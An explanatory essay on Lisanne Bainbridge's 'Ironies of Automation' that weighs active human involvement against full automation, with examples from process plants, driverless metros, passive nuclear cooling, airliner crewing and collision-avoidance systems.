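# Whether the ironies of automation argue for keeping humans in the loop or for full automation

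## What are the ironies of automation, and why do people draw opposite conclusions from them?

The ironies of automation are observations about what happens to a person's job when a machine takes over most of it. The name comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper in the engineering journal *Automatica*. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where control-room operators keep an industrial process within its limits, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated such work to replace human control, planning and problem solving with devices. Bainbridge argued that people usually remain in the system anyway, that their contribution may matter more as the controls become more advanced, and that automation tends to leave them less able to contribute.

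More than forty years later, people cite the paper in disputes over driverless cars and AI agents (software that carries out long tasks in many steps with little supervision). Some use it to argue for giving people a more active part in the work, and others to argue for systems that never need a person to step in.

### What the operator lacks

An operator is working the night shift at a chemical plant. The automatic controls have kept the process steady for five hours tonight, and for most of the past year. Then an alarm sounds because the controls can no longer hold a reactor's temperature, and the operator has to take over.

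A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate". These are often an arbitrary collection, with little support for the person doing them. Typically the operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and either take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't. Designers make errors too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though she noted that people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish.

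Taking over manual control requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. The sense of how much to adjust and when fades without use, so an expert who has spent a year watching may perform like a novice. Our operator may make the reactor's temperature swing and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing it. This happens when something has already gone wrong, and the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

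Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and a classroom course cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The night operator may still lack that feel after five hours in the room, because it comes from making predictions and decisions about the process, which the machine has been doing. Anyone who must act within a minute or two has very little information to go on.

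Bainbridge thought it impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The finding goes back to Norman Mackworth, who took on a commission in 1943 to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection dropped steeply in the first thirty minutes and then declined more slowly. "Impossible" is therefore somewhat too strong, since watchers still catch some signals after half an hour. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's studies,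 but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about whether tired watchers see less well, grow more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking.

An alarm can do the monitoring instead, as it did here, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

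Bainbridge considered one irony more serious than these. The plant's owners installed the controls because the controls do the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that they do it properly. A computer can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so the operator can't verify its decisions step by step as it makes them, only judge whether they look acceptable. An hour before the alarm, our operator might have seen the controls open a valve further than seemed right. But if the controls are there because human judgement was not good enough for this process, the operator had no good reason to trust a hunch over the machine.

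### The premise both camps share

The paradox, as Bainbridge summed it up, is that automation leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process. Both camps accept this and agree that passive monitoring followed by sudden takeover is a bad role for anyone, however able or conscientious.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe how they pooled 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as the machine worked, but they performed worse and understood the situation less well when it failed. Psychologists call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The researchers concede that few of the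 studies tested real operators in complex working conditions.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator. More automation raised the crews' awareness of the situation, and the expected harm to their handling of failures did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation being tested had not failed. The experiment varied the automation of a computer system that helped crews run their procedures, but the fault was a valve in the plant that would not close, and a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also noted that only eight crews served in each condition, and that the crews' own ratings did show the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person no longer follows what the system is doing well enough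 to step in.

The objection about the valve seems right, and it limits what the nuclear result can show about a failure of the automation itself. Still, the premise is a reasonable starting point rather than a law, because the evidence is much better for laboratory tasks than for trained professionals at work. Wickens and colleagues say the question is open for real work settings.

### Where the argument forks

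Laid out in steps, the disagreement looks like this:

1. Automation that runs well for long periods will still, now and then, meet a condition it cannot handle.
2. A person who has only been watching is badly placed to handle that condition at short notice.
3. A design that counts on such a person is therefore weakest at the moment it most needs help.
4. So designers should either (a) restore real work to the person, who will then be ready, or (b) remove the need for the person.

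Steps 1 to 3 do not establish either half of step 4. They don't even show that the plant would be safer without its night operator, since a poor fallback may still prevent some harm. Each conclusion needs a further premise, and the two camps disagree about those premises.

Active involvement, option (a), requires regular work of a kind that keeps people effective. An operator who spends part of each shift adjusting flows by hand will keep a feel for the valves but may still struggle to diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, favor active involvement for AI agents because they hold that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight needs. Their remedies include having people regularly do the underlying task without AI. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) gives another reason to keep people involved.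 Engineers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability to eliminate or control, yet few of their usual solutions, such as procedures and automation, would work without it. If so, a plant that removes its operators also loses the people who compensated for gaps in its design.

Full automation, option (b), requires a machine that can either handle problems alone or stop safely. Stopping is usually easier, because the machine only has to detect that something is wrong and reach a state in which waiting does little harm. Some chemical processes have such a state, but an aircraft in flight does not. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap.

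Her paper also poses a problem for this camp, because designers trying to eliminate the operator created the leftover job. The best answer is to restrict the system to conditions in which it leaves no work for a human. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that developers can do this for AI agents, since nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions or failure of a system built for flexible use.

The two added premises can both be true or both be false. In some plants, an operator could stay sharp and the controls could also shut the process down safely, so the choice depends on cost or on what people want from their work. In plants where neither is possible, the ironies identify a danger but not a way to fix it.

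### The same fork on the road

The standard vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and the dispute mostly concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | If the person does not respond |
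|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watch the road at all times and take over at once when needed | The standard guarantees nothing, though some cars brake to a halt |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked | The car may stop in its lane; it cannot always reach a safe stop |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and handles its own failures | Nothing, while the system is driving | The system brings the car to a safe stop by itself |

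The night operator's watching resembles Level 2. If the operator could read a novel until the alarm sounded, the job would resemble Level 3. Advocates of full automation want Level 4, although SAE International reserves the term "full driving automation" for Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere a typical human driver could. In the argument over the ironies, full automation means any system that, within stated conditions, doesn't depend on a person stepping in in time, so it includes Level 4.

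A Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the person to take over, whereas plant operators allowed themselves fifteen to thirty minutes. The comparison is rough, because a driver can take in a road far faster than an operator can take in a chemical process, but it shows why some developers, including Google, stopped relying on a driver to take over. Under the standard, designers of a Level 4 system may let a passenger take over when something fails, or may rule this out to reduce the risk of a crash.

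The levels of driving automation cannot settle whether a given role is reasonable, because they describe what a design expects of people rather than what people do. A Level 2 driver who neglects the road is still, by definition, the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. It found a gap between what the levels offer and what these groups understand and need, but concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise.

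### Three jobs called "in the loop"

Outside driving, the terms are less precise, and much of the confusion comes from the phrase "human in the loop." It can mean that a person does part of the task, approves each action before it takes effect, or stands by in case something goes wrong. The ironies apply quite differently to each of these roles.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose testing whether the process would produce its result without the person. If it would not, the person is a gate. A judge who consults a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and then decides the sentence, is a gate, and so is a clerk whose signature a decision needs, even if signing is routine. If the process would continue without the person, the person is a switch, able to redirect it but not necessary to it, like a supervisor who watches a fleet of warehouse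 robots on a screen. Many writers call this role "on the loop". The two roles could use almost the same screen, but a person is a gate if the machine acts only with their approval, and a switch if it acts unless they object within ten seconds.

Bainbridge's argument applies fully to standing by, which is the job she described. Baum and Laux draw on her to argue that moving a person from approving each decision to standing by to intervene does not lighten the mental work, since the person must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. Advocates of active involvement instead have in mind a person who does part of the task.

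Approval is the hard case. It looks active, and it does have a causal role, since nothing happens until the user approves it. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, warns that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve.

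Suppose the night operator's control system proposed each valve change and waited for approval instead of acting alone. The operator would no longer have to take over suddenly, and could spend fifteen minutes studying the plant before answering if the process could wait. But approving several hundred changes a week would exercise none of the skills needed to run a reactor, and the operator would still be judging proposals from a machine the owners bought because its decisions are better than the operator's.

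## When did Bainbridge think a machine should act without a person?

Bainbridge answered this in a few lines of her paper, while discussing what operators can do once they have lost track of a process. Her answer depends mainly on how easily the process can stop and how fast a failure does its damage. She offered the conditions as suggestions for discussion, and said the right choice for a particular plant would also depend on its size and complexity, how often its controls fail and the qualities of its operators. She did not number them, but they fit together as a procedure:

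1. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut it down automatically.
2. If stopping is not that easy, and a failure does its damage within a few seconds and without warning, the process needs a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If engineers cannot provide one, and the cost of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.
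3. If the process can safely wait for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
4. If the time available falls in between, a person may be able to "buy time" with responses practised so often that they need little thought. Where an emergency calls for more actions than a person can make in time, the machine should make some of them.

Suppose cutting off the feed in the night operator's chemical plant makes the reactor safe but spoils one batch. Then the controls should cut it off, and the operator can look for the fault afterwards. If stopping would wreck the equipment but the temperature takes ten minutes to become dangerous, the operator has time to investigate first.

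Step 2 rules out active involvement as well as passive monitoring. If nothing changes before the failure, an operator who had run the reactor by hand all night could foresee it no better than one who had only watched. In such cases, giving the person more of the work cannot help, and the alternative to a good machine is not to run the process.

Step 4 is expensive because operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and trainers need to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because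 their operators rarely have to step in.

The procedure has two weak points. First, in the original passage, Bainbridge asks whether a person or a machine should stabilise a process that cannot shut down, but part of her answer is about manual shutdown. That is little help to a pilot in flight. Second, step 1 assumes that the machine can tell when to stop. Bainbridge warns elsewhere that automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wants automatic systems to "fail obviously".

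### Why she still expected people to be there

Bainbridge predicted that there would always be "a substantial human involvement with automated systems", partly because the value of the product does not justify the cost of automating some modes of operation. A plant that starts up twice a year, for example, may never recover the cost of an automatic start-up. She also thought the public would not accept high-risk systems with no people involved.

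Bainbridge's two reasons are about money and consent, not about a person making the system safer. Both can change as automation gets cheaper and people get used to it, so they don't justify the word "always".

Since people would remain, Bainbridge also asked how computers could help them decide, and she found problems with most of the proposals. If the computer gives instructions and the operator only carries them out, the computer might as well trigger a more reliable device. If it gives advice, the operator reacts more slowly than someone who worked out the sequence alone, and gets no practice in thinking. In one study she cited, performance fell when people had a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. She also wondered whether a display could be too good, since operators may learn little about a plant from information they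 never have to think about.

The evidence for computer help came mostly from busy conditions. People controlling a single variable did better by hand, but people in a cockpit simulator, who had many things to attend to, did better with an autopilot. Pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft reported planning more when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. When the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, they reported planning less with the autopilot flying, perhaps because it was already handling the problem. Bainbridge stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. If they have to check its decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

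The paper doesn't fully support either side. Advocates of full automation can cite the automatic shutdown and the rule for very fast failures, but they also have to accept that some processes should not exist. Advocates of active involvement can cite Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, though she offered it only as a way to preserve manual skill. In her conclusion, she wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. That suggests designers should let machines handle the emergencies that leave no time to think, and design the rest so that people have time.

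### Does removing the operator remove human error?

Barry Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, reads Bainbridge's paper as a stronger case for keeping operators. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, places it in the context of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which managers, designers and regulators called for human operators to be eliminated. He argues that removing operators does not remove human error, because people remain part of the larger system. He expects regulators and the public to keep demanding operators because developers cannot yet promise a system free of anomalies, so he expects the ironies to persist.

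His point about error is close to Bainbridge's remark that designers make mistakes too. But he misreads the passage behind step 2. He takes "reliable automatic response is necessary" to mean that operators need enough experience for their reactions to become automatic. Bainbridge meant that the machine must respond, because the failure is too fast for any operator. His misreading removes the clearest case in which she wanted a machine to act alone.

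His accidents don't test the claim either, because each of the systems still had an operator. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then raised its steering limit to silence the alarms. They handed the watch to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. When the ship began to turn more sharply than he expected, he took manual control and made the swings worse, and 298 people were injured. The accident shows how a takeover can go wrong, but it can't show what happens when nobody is there to take over. Even if some human error remains without an operator, there may be less of it. Driverless trains are a better test of the claim.

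### Driverless metros

A metro fits step 1 well. Its trains run on a track closed to other traffic, often with doors along the platform edge, and a train in difficulty can usually brake and wait. Someone may then have to rescue passengers from a tunnel, but stopping the train gives that person time. A robotaxi can stop too, but it may have to do so among moving cars.

Driverless metros began in 1981. The number of cities with at least one fully automated line rose from 13 in 2000 to 60 by the end of 2023, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by UITP, the international association of public transport. Their total length had grown by 75% in three years to 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length. The count predates Riyadh's six driverless lines, which Gulf News' *List* (2025) puts at 176 km, the longest such network in the world.

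This growth weakens the prediction that the public would insist on a human role, at least for trains. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, which operates such lines, reports that passengers in many places no longer much care whether a train has a driver. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and one interviewee said that some Americans feel uneasy without staff on board. Still, the use of such lines in sixty cities is hard to reconcile with a general public refusal. Passengers may not regard a metro as a high-risk system.

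People still work on these systems. RATP Dev describes jobs moving to control centres, maintenance and stations. Two accidents show what can go wrong in that work and in the systems' design.

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama reached the end of its line. According to the operator, the control system sent the train a command to change direction, and the train returned a signal confirming that it had (The Japan Times, 2019). It then ran about 25 metres the wrong way and hit the buffer, injuring 14 people, six of them seriously. Myanmar Digital News reported that three people were monitoring the line but noticed nothing until the collision set off an emergency stop.

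The train could have stopped at any point in those 25 metres, but nothing triggered the brakes because the system had accepted a false confirmation. The accident therefore shows the weakness in step 1. It looks like an error by the designers, who had let a train report a change of direction without making sure that it would move that way. The three people watching, like the night operator, had a few seconds to spot a rare fault that the system was reporting as normal, whereas a driver in the cab would probably have noticed it at once.

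The second accident happened on a normally driverless line in Kuala Lumpur on 24 May 2021. An empty train had broken down, and a driver was moving it manually so that staff could reset it and return it to automatic running. Malay Mail (2021) reported that an official committee found the driver and the control centre had disregarded critical procedures. The empty train went in the wrong direction and collided with one carrying 213 passengers. MalaysiaNow (2021) adds that the committee found technical problems and a communication failure between the driver and the control centre. Here automation had left people a task they rarely performed, in abnormal conditions.

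Strauch is right that human error remains when the driver is removed. In Yokohama the error seems to have been in the design, and in Kuala Lumpur in the manual work that remained. But two accidents cannot show whether driverless lines have more or fewer errors than lines with drivers, and without that comparison his argument does not support putting the driver back.

### Reactors that cool themselves

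Bainbridge's example of a process that can fail within seconds was a pressurised water reactor. After the nuclear chain reaction stops, the fuel keeps giving off heat and can melt if nothing carries that heat away. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Station Blackout*, the manufacturer's account of how one of its reactors would respond to a loss of power, gives the heat as still half of one percent of full power after 36 hours.

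Many older plants rely on electric pumps to cool the reactor after it shuts down. The AP1000, a pressurised water reactor, uses gravity, compressed gas and the natural circulation of hot and cold water instead. A heat exchanger passes heat from the reactor to a large tank of water inside the containment building. The water boils, the steam condenses on the building's steel inner wall, and much of it runs back into the tank. A description of the design posted by APCNEAN, an Argentine association of nuclear professionals, gives the approach as "to eliminate operator action rather than automate it". An automatic pump does the operator's job, but someone may still have to act if it fails, whereas water that falls by gravity needs no pump.

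According to Westinghouse's design document, the AP1000's cooling system can keep the reactor safely shut down for 72 hours without operator action, outside power or the plant's ordinary backup power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami cut off the power for cooling, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force pointed to this capability. Oriani (2012), in a presentation for Westinghouse, quotes the task force as finding that the AP1000 and one other passive design already had many of the features needed to meet its recommendations.

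The reactor doesn't depend on a person during the 72 hours, although its preferred mode of cooling might. In *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions*, Waters (2014) sent the NRC draft answers to its staff's questions about the cooling loop. The designers had proposed changing how condensed water returns to the tank, and the staff asked how long the loop would now last and what "indefinite" operation meant. According to the draft answers, the preferred mode can last at least 72 hours "with limited operator action to prolong its operation". If the operators do nothing, the plant can automatically release its pressure and let water from the tank flow into the reactor.

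A mistake about how much water gets back to the tank would be an example of the error Strauch has in mind, one made by a designer years before any emergency. But engineers and regulators have time to look for such a mistake, as the NRC's staff were doing, while an operator's mistake in a crisis may leave no time to catch it.

In Westinghouse's timeline, operators do step in later, to start small generators for monitoring and lighting and to pump in more water. According to Waters, one purpose of the 72 hours is to allow "ample time for decision-making" and recovery. The designers met step 2 of Bainbridge's procedure with equipment that works without people, which gives operators three days to understand a serious problem and make the kind of decision that step 3 leaves to a person.

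### Airliners

Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as her example of a process that must be stabilised rather than shut down. Some small aircraft can land themselves if the pilot collapses, but airliners still rely on their crew to deal with unexpected faults and decide where to land.

European rules require two pilots on passenger jets. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed. A more ambitious idea is to have only one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas.

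In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the first proposal using published research, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They concluded that the proposal "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. EASA reached a similar view of single-pilot flights in today's cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

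The sleeping pilot is a human fallback who is even further out of the loop than the night operator. According to research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed, people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, though their own small simulator study found no effect on crew performance. The waking pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions until the grogginess had passed. Pilots in the simulator found that hard to do, and several called a fixed recovery time unrealistic.

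Some emergencies allow far less time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within about 15 seconds, and the researchers were unsure whether this is possible.

The pilot who stays awake would work alone for two to two and a half hours while the autopilot flies. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during this period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. A lone pilot also has nobody to catch a mistake. One pilot, dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin, picked the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody noticed the error until the second pilot returned. If the lone pilot falls ill, an instrument would have to detect it, and the researchers found none that could match a colleague in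 the next seat. In an earlier simulation, colleagues took about 90 seconds on average to spot a subtle incapacity.

Some of the proposed remedies follow step 4, with the machine acting first to give a person time to respond. The researchers assumed that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, steer automatically to avoid a collision, and hold a stable course if the lone pilot collapsed. These measures would help, but the aircraft would still need someone who is asleep to wake up and take charge. The proposal therefore weakens the human fallback without removing the need for one, which is a poor result by the standards of either camp. The manufacturers had not proposed an airliner that could diagnose its own faults, choose an airport and land with nobody awake.

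The researchers did not show that flying with one pilot awake is dangerous. They could not estimate how well several of the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had given them no details. EASA has no timetable for changing the rules. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency as calling single-pilot flights "not foreseeable in the next decade". Airbus responded that it expects pilots to "remain at the heart of operations".

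## Does giving people more of the work solve the problem?

Advocates of active involvement think people who act on a process follow it better than people who watch it. The best-known version of their case comes from aviation, where Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, argued for "human-centered" cockpits in the 1990s. He reasoned that pilots are responsible for the safety of a flight, so they must be in command of it. In his view, commanding a flight requires taking part in it, which in turn requires knowing what the automation is doing.

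A critic could hold the manufacturer responsible for the flight instead, which would remove the premise of Billings's argument. Other advocates rely on claims about performance. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies what operators know about the systems they run, stresses the difference between active and passive processing of information. People have to work out what state the system is in before they can choose an action. A night operator who chose the last three valve settings would already know roughly what the reactor was doing when the alarm sounded, and would have some practice at adjusting it.

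People also deal with things the designers did not foresee. Erik Hollnagel and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker give an example in *The ironies of human factors*. Operating-room teams received new monitors for heart-bypass patients, but the standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, the technicians relabelled the channels, reset the sensors and rearranged the screen so that the team could follow these changes. The teams came to call this the "normal" screen, although no designer had planned it. A better monitor would have made this work unnecessary, but Hollnagel and Dekker think there will always be some gap between the work designers imagine and the work people do.

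David Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT, makes a related argument in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He finds that undersea robots, drones and spacecraft meant to work alone tend to end up working with people once they leave the laboratory. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure, and the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. This holds for cameras, but a photographer never has to take over the focusing within seconds to prevent a disaster.

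### Recovering from a failure

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the claim about active processing in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions either alone or with an expert system, a program that recommends choices. Depending on the condition, the program offered suggestions, acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided everything itself. Then it failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

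After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than people who had worked by hand. Partial automation did less harm. Workload was much the same across the conditions, so idleness does not explain the difference well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

A later experiment makes it harder to say which part of the work a person should keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people ran a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in different ways. Having the computer carry out the actions helped them most in normal running, but it also hurt their recovery when the computer failed. Performance was worse when person and computer generated the options jointly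 than when either did it alone. Giving people more of the work can therefore make things worse if it is the wrong work, or if they have to share a step that one party could do better alone.

In the pooled analysis of 18 studies that Wickens and colleagues defend, more automation tended to go with better performance in normal running but worse performance after a complete breakdown. For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and correlated that ranking with the results. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation was +0.51 for normal running, across 16 studies. It was −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, across nine studies, five of which found the expected negative correlation. All but four of the 18 studies used students as participants.

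The researchers found no level of automation below which people handled failures better without losing some routine performance, so they doubted the common advice to aim for a medium level. A plant owner who gives the night operator more to do therefore gives up a little performance every night in return for a better response when something fails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often failures happen and how much damage they do.

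### What happened with trained operators

The nuclear simulator study by Jamieson and Skraaning is the main evidence that the trade-off may not hold for professionals, but it had other problems besides not including an automation failure. Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the study measured awareness. The operators rated how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare normal running with failure.

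The statistics are less one-sided than the published conclusion suggests. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation of four simulator studies, gives the figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The rise in awareness, which contradicts the trade-off, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The result for operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems, which supports the trade-off, was much clearer. People can misjudge their own performance, but these operators were experienced and were describing their own difficulties.

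The other three studies add a little. In one, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. Experts searched the records and found 17 probable cases of a crew losing track of the plant, but after examining them the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect how people handled failures. Its participants worked alone, were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and could choose not to use the automated procedures. The third failed because the researchers could not classify realistic scenarios by level of automation; almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula.

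That last result may matter most to a designer. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines require data on human performance that "do not now exist". If nobody can say how automated a real job is, a laboratory correlation gives only rough guidance on how much of that job to give back to people. The nuclear studies give good reason to doubt the size of the trade-off in control rooms, but they are too few and too flawed to show that it disappears.

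### The machine informs and the person decides

Advocates of active involvement have proposed several ways to divide the work. In the simplest, the machine collects and interprets information, and the person chooses what to do. The night operator's screen might show that coolant flow is falling and that a blocked valve is the likely cause. The operator would then decide whether to open a second valve, slow the reaction or shut down.

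The pooled analysis seems to strongly support this design. Six of the studies compared automation that only informs people with automation that also helps choose the action. In those six, the correlation between adding help with the choice and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, much more negative than the −0.34 for all the studies. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, and recommended leaving them some part in those choices wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

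The figure of −0.90 is not a reliable estimate of the effect. Only two of the six studies measured how people performed after the automation failed completely, and both came from the same Berlin group, which included two of the researchers who pooled the studies. The idea does fit what Endsley and Kiris found.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared three ways of running a simulated combat flight: participants did everything by hand, the computer found and identified the target while participants controlled weapon release, or the computer did everything. Both kinds of automation reduced errors in keeping the aircraft on track, but people were more alert when they kept the release decision, responding faster on a separate monitoring task than under full automation.

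The design assumes that people will judge the information and not just act on it. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, where one aid highlighted aircraft that might conflict and a more advanced aid automated more of the task. Having both aids helped when the advanced one failed but the highlighting still worked. When the highlighting failed too, people still made the decisions but detected fewer of the failures, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention to particular aircraft.

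AI may make this over-reliance worse. Macnamara (2026) notes that researchers first identified it with simple, rule-based systems, and suggests that people may unknowingly defer more to systems built to imitate experts. An operator shown only one likely cause may never consider another.

### Control shifts with workload

Another approach changes the division of work during the task. Engineers call it adaptive automation. Ballas (1992) describes a version for pilots with two tasks:

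1. The pilot performs both tasks by hand.
2. One of them becomes harder, for example because more targets appear.
3. The computer takes over the other task, so the pilot can concentrate.
4. When the difficulty falls again, the pilot takes the second task back.

Ballas was concerned with step 4, where the pilot has been away from the task and has to work out what happened in the meantime. This is a small version of the takeover problem, but it happens at a quiet moment while the computer is still working, so a slow start does less harm.

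A research review by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes adaptive automation as a promising way to reduce complacency, loss of awareness and the decay of manual skill. It lists poor performance and high workload among the conditions that can trigger a change in how much is automated. A system can also hand work back when the person has too little to do, which is closer to what the night operator needs.

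Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive systems with fixed automation or manual control. Performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures by about 0.30, while workload fell by about 0.50. These benefits are modest to moderate, and their exact sizes are somewhat suspect because all three estimates have margins of exactly 0.25 on either side, which would be a strange coincidence for results from different sets of studies. The analysis also combines comparisons with fixed automation and with manual control, and an improvement over manual control does not show that shifting control is better than leaving the machine in charge.

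There is almost no evidence about the effect on skill. Only two of the studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support. Johnson also reports that unexpected changes could leave people unsure who was in control, and that systems triggered by poor performance sometimes made people more anxious, perhaps because the machine took over just after they had made a mistake.

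Shifting control to the machine helps most when a person is overloaded and the machine is working. The night operator becomes overloaded when the controls fail, so the system can't take over the work. The most it can do is prepare the operator by handing over some of the work on ordinary nights.

### The person acts and the machine steps in

The third design reverses the roles of the night operator and the machine. The person does the task, while the machine watches for a particular danger and intervenes if the person doesn't. Machines are well suited to this monitoring because they don't get worse at it after half an hour.

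Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar case. Sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and the car warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does not brake hard enough. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared crash records and found that cars with both the warning and the automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without the equipment. Careful drivers may have been more likely to buy it, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Drivers still steer, brake and watch the road, so they lose very little practice.

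Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until the pilot has almost no time left, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. By the early 2020s the system had saved more than ten pilots, including a student who passed out during a hard turn in 2016. The designers prioritized staying out of the pilot's way over preventing every crash, because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

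Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can activate itself. It picks a runway based on the weather, fuel and terrain, announces the emergency over the radio, then lands and stops the aircraft. US regulators first approved it in 2020. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. According to the company operating the aircraft, the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave the system in control. The landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test, but one landing is little evidence of how often it would fail.

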